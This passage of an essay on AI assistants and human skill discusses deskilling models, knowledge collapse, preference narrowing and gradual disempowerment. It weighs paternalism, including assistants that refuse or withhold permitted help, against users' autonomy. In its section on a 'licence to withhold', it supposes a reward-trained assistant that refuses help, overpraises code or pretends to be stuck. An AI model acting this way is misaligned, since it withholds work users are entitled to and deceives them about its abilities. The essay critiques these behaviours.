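All of these losses depend on the assumption that people learn only from work they do without AI. The customer-support agents who still handled chats faster when their tool went down seem to have learned from it, and so did some of the students who asked for explanations. If working with AI taught people as much as working without it, the long-run loss would disappear. Caosun and Aral also hold the quality of the tool fixed. If α rose above 1.25, long-run output would rise too, although the programmer's unaided skill would still fall. But they note that people tend to check a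 familiar tool's output less carefully, which would lower β and make things worse than the model predicts. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how fast any real programmer forgets.

### Shared knowledge as a by-product

Caosun and Aral's worker bears most of the loss herself, whereas Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a loss that falls mainly on other people. Their example is a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. Fixing it gives her a working system. If she also writes up the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, many others benefit but she gains little. If an AI system fixes the bug for her, she may have nothing to write up.

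Their model has four main assumptions:

1. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
2. When people make an effort to understand their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Each person's addition is too small to benefit her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to try.
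3. AI gives advice about the particular case. The more accurate the advice, the less reason people have to make an effort.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.

If X is the precision of shared knowledge today, its precision in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Better advice lowers e, which lowers X′. With less general knowledge, understanding one's own case is also less useful, so the next generation tries even less.

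Whether this spiral can continue until no knowledge is left depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. The critical value here is 4, at which people cut their effort by 4% when the reward falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. With an elasticity of ε, people therefore choose an effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, this effort shrinks faster than X² as X falls, so people do too little to maintain a small stock of knowledge.

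When the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice reduces shared knowledge, but the amount settles above zero. When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with enough shared knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses all of it. Once AI advice is accurate enough, every community in this second case loses all its shared knowledge. In both cases, welfare may rise at first as advice improves, but it eventually falls and approaches zero as advice becomes perfect.

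That last result sounds absurd, and it depends on the first assumption and on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. If a system reliably told a doctor which drug to prescribe, its advice would presumably contain the relevant medical knowledge, and the patient would recover even if the doctor didn't know why. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects to the fixed division between kinds of knowledge and the assumption that AI can't produce the general kind.

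Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this. In one extension, AI systems produce some general knowledge, for example by finding mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it if AI can't fully replace what people discover. In a second extension, AI also helps people pool what they know, and the original result holds only if this help doesn't improve too quickly as the advice becomes more accurate.

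The second assumption, that people ignore what their learning does for others, is more believable, and it explains why individually sensible choices go wrong. But *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, so nobody knows whether it is above or below 4. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. She argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change the model's stability results.

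The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where public knowledge sharing fell by 25%, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The drop fits the first step of the process, in which people turn to AI and contribute less. It doesn't show that programmers collectively know less, since some of the posts that people didn't write might only have repeated old questions.

Everyone in this model understands her situation and benefits from the AI advice she gets, given what everyone else does. An assistant perfectly aligned with each user's informed preferences would produce the same decline, so correcting people's preferences one at a time wouldn't prevent it.

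### Changing what people want

In both economic models, people's goals stay the same. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems will change those goals. They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to a person's well-being, and link this definition to Sen and Nussbaum.

Mitelut and colleagues argue, much as Russell does about clicks, that an intent-aligned system has to satisfy people, which is easier if their wants are few and predictable. The system can make them so without seeking power or deceiving anyone. Mitelut and colleagues add that people's sense of being in control is unreliable, so they may not notice when they lose control. They conclude that intent-aligned systems reduce agency "by design rather than accident".

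Their simulations start with a person choosing among four options. The first always pays 1, the second pays 4 a quarter of the time, the third pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth pays 100 one time in a hundred, so all four are worth the same on average. An AI system watches her choose at random 10,000 times and updates its estimate of each option's value after each choice. It should be indifferent between the options, but chance alone led it to favour some over others. Over ten runs, it ranked the first option best 23% of the time, the second 28%, the third 31% and the fourth 18%.

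In the next simulation, the value she places on each option drifts at random, and without an AI she keeps choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends whatever it expects her to value most. Each recommendation also slightly raises the value she places on that option, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Over 10,000 choices, she comes to choose one option almost exclusively, because the random influences largely cancel out while many small nudges in the same direction add up. Her total reward is higher than it was without the AI, so a measure of satisfaction would show an improvement.

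The result depends on that nudge, which the researchers put in by hand. Under their rule, every recommendation changes the person, and nothing like boredom pulls her back towards the options she has neglected. The AI system doesn't learn that changing people makes them easier to please. When the researchers gave the system a fixed picture of her original values, she still lost options, though to a lesser extent. When they put a hard limit on how far it could shift her values, she kept them. They call this last result trivial and propose a separate objective that penalises losses of agency.

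The simulations show that a weak but steady influence on what people want can outweigh much stronger random ones. They don't show that real assistants have such an influence, or that training would lead an assistant to use it. A better test would be to train a system to win approval, leave it free to find its own methods, and see whether its users' goals became narrower. But this would still measure what people choose, and someone can stop choosing an option without losing the ability to choose it.

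### When people are no longer needed

People can also lose influence while keeping all their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through incremental progress in AI, without any hostile system. As AI systems outcompete people at work and in producing culture, people lose their roles in the economy and other institutions and become less able to keep those institutions in line with human values.

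A software company that can't operate without its programmers has to listen when they object to a product. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the company can ignore them, even if they can all still debug perfectly. Teaching programmers to find the bugs in their own code wouldn't change this. Protecting their influence would take a different aim, such as preserving people's power to act.

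Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that the process could begin before AI systems replace anyone. People working with AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, but their work might reflect their own values less.

The argument depends on AI improving until it can do most of what people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios share. People's influence also doesn't depend entirely on being useful. Retired people have a good deal of political power in many democracies, although few employers need them. It is much less certain that voting rights would still give people power in a country that hardly needed anyone's work.

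### Leaving it to schools, employers and law

If the harm is collective, perhaps an assistant is the wrong place to deal with it. An assistant that withheld an answer to protect shared knowledge would make its user worse off today and barely benefit her in return, and she could switch to a competitor that answered. A professional exam or a legal requirement applies to everyone, so nobody gains by avoiding it.

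The economic models partly support this reply. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare, without anyone having to accept worse advice. They also suggest that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic, which makes collapse less likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly predicts that society will manage much of the risk of gradual loss of control after AI systems are built, by the way it integrates them and meets people's needs.

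Schools coped well with calculators. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews of classroom studies that found calculators improved students' skills. But a calculator does one part of a mathematics problem, while a chatbot can do the whole assignment, and students can use it at home.

Employers are less likely to prevent this loss. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* recommends judging performance over longer periods, which would bring the manager's choice in the table closer to the worker's. MIT Sloan reports that Eric So, one of its professors, thinks organisations can take specific steps to protect their knowledge from the constant pressure to outsource thinking to AI. But these measures depend on managers, whose short-sightedness creates the trap. A firm that pays for a junior's slow first years may also lose her to a competitor that didn't, and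 each firm can hope that another will train the next generation. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that the supply of new senior experts is already under threat, because today's experts built their judgment under conditions that are now eroding.

Law could bind all firms at once, but it isn't necessarily less intrusive than an assistant that second-guesses its users. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that adds noise to AI advice. In their model, if the accuracy of advice would otherwise exceed the ideal level, the best policy is to cap it permanently. The MIT Stone Center's summary says a temporary moratorium must come first, but the paper says this is unnecessary where shared knowledge is still plentiful. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible. It would also give current patients worse advice for the sake of future doctors, a much greater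 imposition than offering a trainee a hint.

The reply also assumes that schools, employers and governments will keep responding to people's interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for regulation and international coordination too, but if its argument is correct, these will become harder to obtain as institutions need people less.

Even so, the reply seems right about who should decide in most of these cases. A developer can't know how many debuggers a company needs or how many doctors should be able to diagnose without AI. But if a hospital wants junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's answer, the software needs a setting that delays the answer. The developer has to provide that setting, and the hospital can decide when to use it.

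The reply doesn't work for training signals. No school or employer chooses which ratings go into a reward model, and a law could at most require developers to choose better ones. If thumbs-up ratings favour flattery or dependence, the developer is already shaping how millions of people get help, whether it means to or not. The developer can give those ratings less weight without refusing anyone's request.

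## Whether aiming at capability is paternalistic

Protecting users' skills may take something away from them, while giving some ratings less weight does not. If a programmer asks for finished code every day, an assistant that aims at her capability may eventually offer her something else, and she could reasonably object that she never asked it to improve her skills.

### What counts as paternalism

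John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that power may be used over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. The rule excludes children, since it covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill also allowed a passer-by to seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him cross. For an AI assistant, a user's loss of skill is nearly always like the risky bridge, because the loss is uncertain and there is plenty of time for a warning.

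The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if

1. her act, or her failure to act, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the other person hasn't consented, and
3. she does it only because she believes it will make the other better off or serve the other's interests or values.

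An assistant that warns the programmer and then hands over the code doesn't meet the first condition. If it delays the code because she asked it to, it doesn't meet the second. If it delays the code because her employer needs people who can debug, it doesn't meet the third.

Refusing to help someone is less clearly a way of interfering with them. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin discusses a man who refuses to help a friend build shelves because he thinks she relies on others too much for her own good. He leaves her as free to build them as she was before, but Shiffrin still counts the refusal as paternalistic because he has put his judgement in place of hers on a matter that is hers to decide. On Shiffrin's view, an assistant that withheld code to make the programmer practise would be paternalistic even if the programmer could get the code elsewhere in a minute.

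The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism stops people from harming themselves only when their choice isn't really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides fully voluntary choices. Suppose the programmer wrongly believes that reading the assistant's code will teach her as much as writing her own. If the assistant pauses once to correct her, that is soft paternalism at most. If she understands the correction and still wants the code, withholding it is hard paternalism.

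### Overriding a competent adult

Mill thought that the most ordinary person knows far more about her own circumstances than anyone else can. The programmer knows about her four o'clock deadline, her plan to move into management and her sick child at home, while the assistant has only her request for code. Even if the assistant were right about her skill, it would be treating her decision about her own working life as needing someone else's approval.

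Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, rejects the idea that autonomy is inviolable. Drawing on behavioural economics and social psychology, she argues that people's decisions are so irrational, so often, that they undermine their own goals. She concludes that in many cases people would reach those goals more effectively if the government prevented them from acting on their decisions.

Her argument does not apply well to AI assistants, because a company can change an assistant's behaviour overnight without telling anyone, whereas a government has to publish its laws and can be voted out. The argument also needs good evidence that a person's choice defeats their own goals, and nobody has yet followed users of AI assistants for long enough to show that. An assistant that withheld finished code would deny the user a sure benefit today to prevent a loss that may not happen.

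### One view of a good life

The economist Robert Sugden has a different objection, to the capability approach itself. Sen connects a person's well-being to her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and relies on democratic discussion to judge what that is. Sugden instead follows Mill in valuing her freedom to act on whatever desires she has, given a fair starting share of resources. He sees no need for a collective judgement about what is valuable in life. Once other people make that judgement, they may feel entitled to restrict the options they judged not to be valuable. An AI developer makes such a judgement about the programmer if it counts being able to debug as a capability, but not being free to finish at four and forget about computers.

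In *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2011) replies that Sugden's criticism succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen, which Sen himself criticises for leaving too little room for liberty. He adds that Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have, as long as they don't harm others.

Sugden's own alternative supports human capability more than his criticism suggests. He thinks having more opportunity is in everyone's interest, because it lets people satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have. This gives the programmer equally good reason to keep her skills and to keep access to finished code, so Sugden's argument favours an assistant that offers both code and lessons and lets her choose. *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* accepts much of Sugden's criticism of behavioural economics but adds that people also care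 how they come to a choice, because they value a sense of agency. Someone with all the opportunity Sugden recommends might therefore still mind if a machine made all her choices.

Deneulin (2002), in *Perfectionism, Paternalism and Liberalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argues that policies based on the approach "cannot avoid promoting one certain conception of the human good". She was writing about economic development, but the argument seems to hold for AI assistants too. Coaching users in reasoning and planning implies that a reasoned, planned life is better than an unplanned one, and contemplatives and people content to live without plans may disagree.

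Defenders of aiming at capability can answer that building an assistant to maximise output isn't neutral either. That's true, but it only shows that the developer has to choose an aim, and users can still ask why it chose capability.

A more useful answer is to choose as few capabilities as possible. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* points out that once people start naming capabilities, it isn't obvious where to stop. It describes how the philosopher Rutger Claassen tries to limit the list by building his theory, which he calls moderately perfectionist, around one central capability, "navigational agency". This is roughly the ability to move between social practices and choose among them. A developer that protected only this would have no view about debugging, but it would be concerned about a user who could no longer change jobs or who couldn't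 imagine another way to live.

### One company's view, a billion users

Even if a company's view of human capability were correct, people could still object to getting it from a company. A school board decides what children should learn, but it answers to parents, and the next town may decide differently, so people can compare the results. *Positive Alignment* cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one company's default applies everywhere, a mistake in it may go unnoticed because nobody is living differently enough to reveal it. Mill defended eccentric ways of living, which he called experiments in living, partly because he thought others could learn from them.

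*Positive Alignment* answers this by proposing "polycentric" governance, meaning many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, and assistants that communities can customise. Some of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where the power it wants to spread is concentrated. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a village or a trade union that customises an assistant can only change the settings the developer provides, and the developer can remove those in the next update.

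Training an AI only to follow instructions wouldn't remove the paternalism problem, because training on ratings also shapes how people learn. But the objection is a reason for a company to publish its view of which abilities matter, keep that view modest, and let others replace it.

### A licence to withhold and steer

If an assistant's only job is to do what its user asks, she can usually tell when it has failed, because she didn't get what she wanted. If its job is to improve her abilities, the company that runs it can explain almost any failure as good for her. A short hint costs less to generate than a finished program, so a company that wanted to save money could have its assistant give hints instead and claim that it was teaching users.

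Training could make this worse without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose developers reward an assistant for how well users perform when it is unavailable. The assistant would earn a reward by explaining things well, but it might also earn one by refusing to help or by overpraising code that users write by hand. It might even pretend to be stuck so that users have to find the bug themselves, which could be an effective way to improve their skills.

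Fixed limits answer this objection better than good intentions do, since good intentions are what create the licence. An assistant should never pretend to be unable to do something, or give worse work than it could without saying so. If it holds anything back, it should tell the user what and why, and a competent adult should be able to get the answer by asking again. An assistant could follow all these rules and still offer a lot of teaching.

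### Whether an option needs practice

The standard defence of the capability approach is that it protects people's options without forcing anything on them. This defence is weakest for skills that fade without practice. If a programmer can stay able to debug only by doing it regularly, then guaranteeing that option means requiring the programmer to practise.

*Capability Paternalism* (Claassen 2014) argues that a capability theory is paternalistic to the extent that it requires governments to promote functionings and not just capabilities. Defenders of capability theories usually say that governments will do this only in exceptional cases. Nussbaum, for instance, lets governments require schooling of children, and thinks the case for promoting a functioning grows stronger the more that other capabilities depend on it. Claassen derives from her exceptions five categories of functionings that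 a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting. He warns that some of these categories tend to expand until the exceptions become common.

He thinks that whether they do will depend on how high a minimum the theory sets for each capability, how many capabilities it lists, and how it treats people who lost a capability through their own choices. Caosun and Aral's model can give rough numbers for the first two. In the model, a worker's long-run skill depends on the share of work she does without AI, so a designer who guarantees her half her potential skill has to make her do half the work herself.

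| Share of potential skill guaranteed | Debugging by hand, out of 10 hours a week | Four such skills, out of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 32 hours |

Real programmers may keep a skill with much less practice, especially if they also learn from work they do with AI. But if the minimum were high for many skills, the programmer would have little use for her assistant, and her employer would have little reason to pay for it.

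Claassen's question about responsibility applies here too. Suppose the programmer understood the warning, accepted finished code for three years, and now wants her skill back. A designer who holds her responsible for the loss owes her nothing more, but one who doesn't has to keep bringing her back up to the minimum and will be tempted to stop her from falling below it again.

Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, also doubts Nussbaum's suggestion that separating capabilities from functionings avoids paternalism. He seems to be right about practised skills. But a designer can sometimes protect the ability to relearn a skill instead of the skill itself. The programmer who no longer debugs could still have good exercises, a colleague who knows how to debug, and an employer who will give her time to relearn, none of which requires her to practise now. This works only if relearning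 is reasonably quick, and it can't replace the general capacities people need to learn anything.

Mill made an exception to his principle for people who want to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justifies letting people choose. Dworkin drew from this a narrow principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. A programmer who gives up debugging is in a very different position, since she can resume practice whenever she likes. Handing every decision in one's life to an assistant for decades would be closer to selling oneself into slavery.

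### Formal conditions for helping someone

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) extends Sen's formula for a person's capability set to distinguish real help from what only looks like help. The extended formula includes the society she lives in as well as her resources and skills, because a nearby library is no use to her if custom keeps her out.

They then evaluate the set in two ways. Q* contains the combinations that keep her above a minimum level of each basic capability. They use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the basic ones. The set M contains the combinations that are best by her own standards. A function v scores each combination separately for each of her goals, and a combination belongs to M if no other is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari insist that v reflects her well-informed, considered plan of life. They use u for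 passing desires that may conflict with that plan.

An AI system may act on her only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Q* must not become empty. She must still have at least one way to live above every minimum.
- For each combination in M beforehand, she must afterwards have one that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

The programmer's case illustrates the second condition. On her first day she could finish one program a week and be home by six, or two if she stayed late. If output and free evenings are her only goals, both combinations are in M. A year later her unaided skill has declined, but with the assistant she can finish two programs a week and still be home by six.

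| After a year | Can she match "one program, home by six"? | Can she match "two programs, staying late"? | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant available | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Assistant offline | No | No | Broken |
| Assistant available, and she also has the goal of writing programs that are all her own work | No | No | Broken |

So the same assistant is acceptable for a programmer who cares about output and free evenings, but unacceptable for one who also cares about her craft. This largely answers Sugden's worry, since whether the lost skill counts depends on her own goals. The condition is also very strict if taken literally, because no gain in output could make up for even a slight loss of craft unless she measures both on a single scale, which the model permits.

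In London and Heidari's model, an assistant's help is also a matter of degree. A smart speaker that plays music on command expands what its users can do, but for many of them it improves neither their basic capabilities nor their ability to pursue their goals. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit; a meaningful benefit improves at least one of the two.

The model has a serious gap concerning deskilling. It covers competent adults at the moment they deal with an AI system, and treats their characteristics and values as fixed. London and Heidari recognise that both skills and societies change with what people do, and that choosing the time span is itself an ethical decision, but they leave this issue out of the model. Each of the programmer's requests enlarges her options when judged separately, so each passes the model's test. Only a comparison of her first day with her last would reveal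 a problem, and if her goals shrink along with her skill, even that comparison will not reveal it.

The starting point matters just as much when an assistant withholds something. A programmer who buys a debugging tutor that never writes finished code has lost nothing compared with having no tutor. But if a company sells her an assistant that writes code, lets her come to depend on it, and then switches it to giving hints, she loses options she had planned around. London and Heidari observe that relying on a system for important tasks makes a person vulnerable to its faults. Suddenly switching the assistant to teaching could harm her in much the same way.

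### When overriding someone is justified

London and Heidari borrow an example of justified paternalism from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them wants the uptown train. Absorbed in the conversation, he says goodbye and jumps onto the downtown one. His friend pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified if all of the following hold:

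- She knows what he would choose, given his own goals, if he were well informed.
- He doesn't know some fact that would change his choice.
- She can't tell him in time.
- The burden she puts on him isn't greater than the risk to him of missing the better option. Stopping the whole train would have been too much.

An assistant will rarely satisfy the condition about time, because it can nearly always tell the user its concern. If it believes finished code is weakening the programmer's skills, it can say so in one sentence above the code. London and Heidari also expect anyone acting on another person's behalf to misjudge that person's goals fairly often. They conclude that designers should minimize paternalistic interactions wherever possible.

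They contrast real assistance with five wrongs, and an AI company could commit any of them against the programmer.

| Wrong | What it involves | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricting her for her own good when the four conditions don't all hold | The assistant refuses to write code she needs, when a warning would have done |
| Coercion | Threatening to make her worse off, without any right to, unless she chooses as someone else wishes | The company threatens to lock her saved projects until she completes its exercises |
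| Deception | Shaping what she knows so that she chooses differently | The assistant pretends it can't find the fault |
| Exploitation | Influencing her for someone else's material gain | The company encourages dependence because dependent users renew |
| Domination | Having enough power over her choices that she serves another's goals, whatever her own are | The company controls what she knows and which tools she can use, and she works as it prefers |

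Domination is the broadest of these, and unjustified paternalism and exploitation are forms of it. Coercion and deception are often the means. The row on exploitation raises a problem for the view that assistants should leave people alone, because a company can give the programmer every answer she asks for and still wrong her by profiting from the effect on her skill.

### Consent given in advance

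The easiest way for a system to avoid paternalism is to ask the user first. London and Heidari give the example of someone who knows he sends messages he regrets when drunk, so he installs software that blocks them until he solves some simple maths problems. They consider such restrictions permissible because the user sets them up himself to prevent behaviour he can foresee, and limits their duration and scope. An older adult might similarly arrange for a system to cut off scam calls.

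The programmer could make a similar arrangement. On Monday she tells her assistant not to show her finished code until she has spent fifteen minutes looking for the fault. At a quarter to five on Friday, with a customer waiting, she asks for the code at once. Unlike the drunk man, she can think clearly, and she knows something she didn't know on Monday, though the assistant might mistake her request for the weakness she warned it about. An assistant usually can't tell an emergency from an excuse. It should remind her of the rule and then let her break it, unless she had asked in advance for a stricter one. If she breaks it every day, the assistant can ask whether she still wants it.

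*Positive Alignment* uses consent to distinguish guidance from imposition. In consented guidance, users authorise a system to bring their current behaviour into line with their higher-order goals. In what the paper calls "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those goals. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, and others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. The paper also warns that a system meant to encourage flourishing becomes paternalistic if it hides its values, pushes everyone towards a few of them and presents its nudges as kindness.

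This test works well for a setting that a user turns on deliberately, but less well for the many people who never open the settings. Agreeing to a company's terms of service doesn't authorise it to improve you. Ferdman's doubt about optional features also applies here, since the users who most need the teaching mode may be the least likely to choose it. Asking every new user one clear question, and repeating it after a few months, would reach more of these users than a menu. But some will still click past the question, and the developer has to choose a default for them.

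### Teaching, nudging and defaults

A nudge, as popularized by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything or changing prices much. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. "Nudging and Boosting" (2017), by Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, contrasts nudges with boosts, which improve people's competence to make their own choices.

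Medical tests show the difference between nudging and boosting. Suppose 1% of the women who are screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Many people, doctors included, would guess that a woman with a positive result very probably has cancer. The real chance is easier to see by counting people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 who don't have it, so only about one in eleven women who test positive has cancer. An assistant could nudge a worried user by putting a large "book a second test" button at the top of its reply, or boost her by showing her how to turn percentages into counts of people, which she can then do for any test.

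Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention and seeing what people do. If they go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was probably a boost. A designer who aims at capability already has to measure how people perform unaided, so this test would take little extra work.

Boosts are also harder to impose. A default pension works on people who never notice it, but nobody learns to count heads without paying attention, so a user who doesn't want the lesson can ignore it. That answers much of the worry about hidden steering. But an assistant that insists on teaching before it answers still interferes with its user as much as one that insists on anything else, and the developer still chooses which competence to teach.

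Thaler and Sunstein also argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first. Likewise, when a user pastes in broken code without instructions, an assistant has to choose whether to fix it silently, fix it and explain, or ask what she has tried. Repeated over a year, any of these responses will shape a trainee.

The need for some default doesn't justify a strong one, or one that is tedious to change. But it does mean that developers who give finished answers by default can't claim to be leaving people alone. Because the evidence on how AI affects skill is mixed, fixing the code and explaining the fault in two lines seems a sensible default. The explanation takes a hurried user a few seconds to read, and anyone can turn it off.

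### Homework, a scan and a tax return

Suppose a twelve-year-old pastes in a fractions worksheet and asks for the answers. Neither Mill's principle nor London and Heidari's model protects this request, because both are about competent adults. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults hold in trust by keeping options available until the children can choose for themselves. Arithmetic opens many options, so requiring practice is acceptable here. But the authority to require it belongs to parents and teachers, and a software company doesn't get that authority just because the user is young. On a school's account, the assistant should follow the teacher's settings. If the account is unsupervised, it should explain the first problem and invite the child to try the next. A flat refusal would probably achieve little, since students in one experiment learned more from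 immediate answers with explanations than from hints.

A university student of twenty is an adult, and if she wants to waste her tuition fees, her own good is no reason to stop her. But she accepted the course's rules when she enrolled, other students compete with her for marks, and future employers will rely on her degree. For these reasons, an assistant supplied by the university can withhold answers to graded work without being paternalistic. If the same student is teaching herself Italian for pleasure and asks for a translation of an exercise, the assistant should give it to her, perhaps with a note on the grammar.

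A surgeon planning an operation asks an AI system to mark the edges of a tumour on a scan. The hospital has set the system to show its answer only after she has marked the edges herself. She may find this irritating, but it isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because the hospital does it for the patients' benefit rather than hers. The hospital wants someone in the operating theatre who can notice when the system is wrong.

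A patient shouldn't get worse care today so that the surgeon will be more skilled next year. Having the surgeon mark the scan before seeing the system's reading avoids most of that conflict, since the operation still benefits from both readings. In an emergency, the system should show its reading immediately. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill by using AI is unsettled, which is a reason to prefer a one-minute precaution over a month without AI. If the hospital has radiologists who practise reading scans unaided, it may decide that its surgeons don't need to.

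Finally, a self-employed gardener uploads her receipts and asks an assistant to complete her tax return. She has never wanted to understand tax. Nobody else depends on her ability to calculate depreciation, and she would soon leave an accountant who insisted on teaching her. Teaching her anyway would expand what she can do without advancing any of her goals, which is a weak benefit in London and Heidari's terms, and it would take up her evening.

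So the assistant should just prepare her tax return. But she signs it and pays the penalty if it is wrong, so the assistant should point out the few entries that rest on judgement, such as how much of her van's mileage was for work, and ask her to confirm them. A trainee accountant might upload the same receipts with the same words and need a different kind of help. The assistant can't tell from the request which of them it is dealing with, so it would do better to ask than to guess.

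## How value learning could represent capability

An assistant can ask whether a user wants to learn or just wants the job done, but the answer changes nothing unless the system's objective accounts for it. Value learning systems infer what to pursue from what people do, rate or say, and most represent what a person wants but not what she can do. Representing capability takes only one extra variable, but deciding how much weight to give it is much harder.

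### The assistance game in symbols

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define an assistance game by listing its parts. With slightly simpler letters than theirs, it is

G = ⟨ S, H, M, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ ⟩

- S is the set of situations the world can be in, which both players can see.
- H and M are the actions open to the human and to the machine.
- T gives the probability of each next situation, given the present one and both players' actions.
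- Θ is the set of possible goals. The true goal is θ, and only the human knows it.
- R(s, h, m; θ) is the reward both players receive when the human does h and the machine does m in situation s.
- P₀ gives the starting probabilities, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

At each step the human acts first. The machine watches, updates its beliefs about θ and then acts. Together they try to maximise the expected total reward

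J = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

For a programmer with an AI assistant, s is the state of her code and θ is what she wants the program to do. To learn θ from her actions, the assistant needs a model of how she chooses them. A common model assumes that she picks action h with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, h; θ)), where Q is how good the action is for her goal and β is how reliably she picks good actions. If she is choosing between two lines of code and the right one has a Q 1 higher than the wrong one, she picks the right line 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

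The game could therefore represent her skill through H, the things she is able to try, or through β, how well she chooses among them. In the standard game, neither changes with the help she gets. If the machine wrote all her code for a thousand steps, the model would still predict that she works as well alone afterwards as before. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) says that research on shared autonomy, where a person and a machine steer the same vehicle or robot, has generally made the same assumption.

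The definition allows a designer to include her skill in s. But both players can see s, and nobody can see skill directly, not even the person who has it.

### Adding skill as a hidden state

Let k be the programmer's unaided skill. The extended game needs three changes:

1. Skill moves. Next step's skill k′ depends on k, on what she does and on what the machine does, so a finished program and a hint can lead to different values of k′.
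2. Skill affects her actions. Her β, and perhaps her H, now depend on k.
3. The machine has to estimate both θ and k from what it sees her do.

Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues set up a teaching problem in this way. The hidden state is the student's whole way of acting, and the teacher earns a reward whenever the gap between the student's performance and an expert's shrinks. They could not solve the problem directly because nobody had a good enough model of how a lesson changes the way a person drives or writes, so their program broke an expert's performance into short component skills, worked out which ones a student lacked, and built drills from them. They tested it on people learning to park a simulated car with a joystick or to write Balinese characters. Practising component skills improved performance by around 40% compared with practising the whole task. Drills fitted to each student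 added up to 25% more, but with only 20 to 25 people per task, this gain fell just short of statistical significance.

People's skills can also improve, and an assistant that treats skill as fixed will keep offering help they have outgrown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked facts with and without AI help. Between two waves of the experiment, the rater pool's unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the form of help that had worked best in earlier tests no longer gave the raters any detectable benefit.

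A hidden state is only useful if someone can estimate it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. They fitted a statistical model that separately estimated each person's ability at the start, ability at the end and the change between the two. For people who had asked for help, predictions based on their performance with AI overestimated how well they did afterwards. People who did more of the reasoning themselves while help was available gained more ability, though this is a correlation. A system that estimates k therefore has to observe people working alone at least some of the time.

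Leaving k out can reverse a conclusion about whether an assistant helps. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker who chooses how much effort to put in. Her output depends on that effort plus what her skill and the AI contribute together. If her skill is fixed and the AI is reliable, a better AI raises output, even though she puts in less effort. If her effort can move her skill up or down one level at a time, a better AI can lower average output in the long run.

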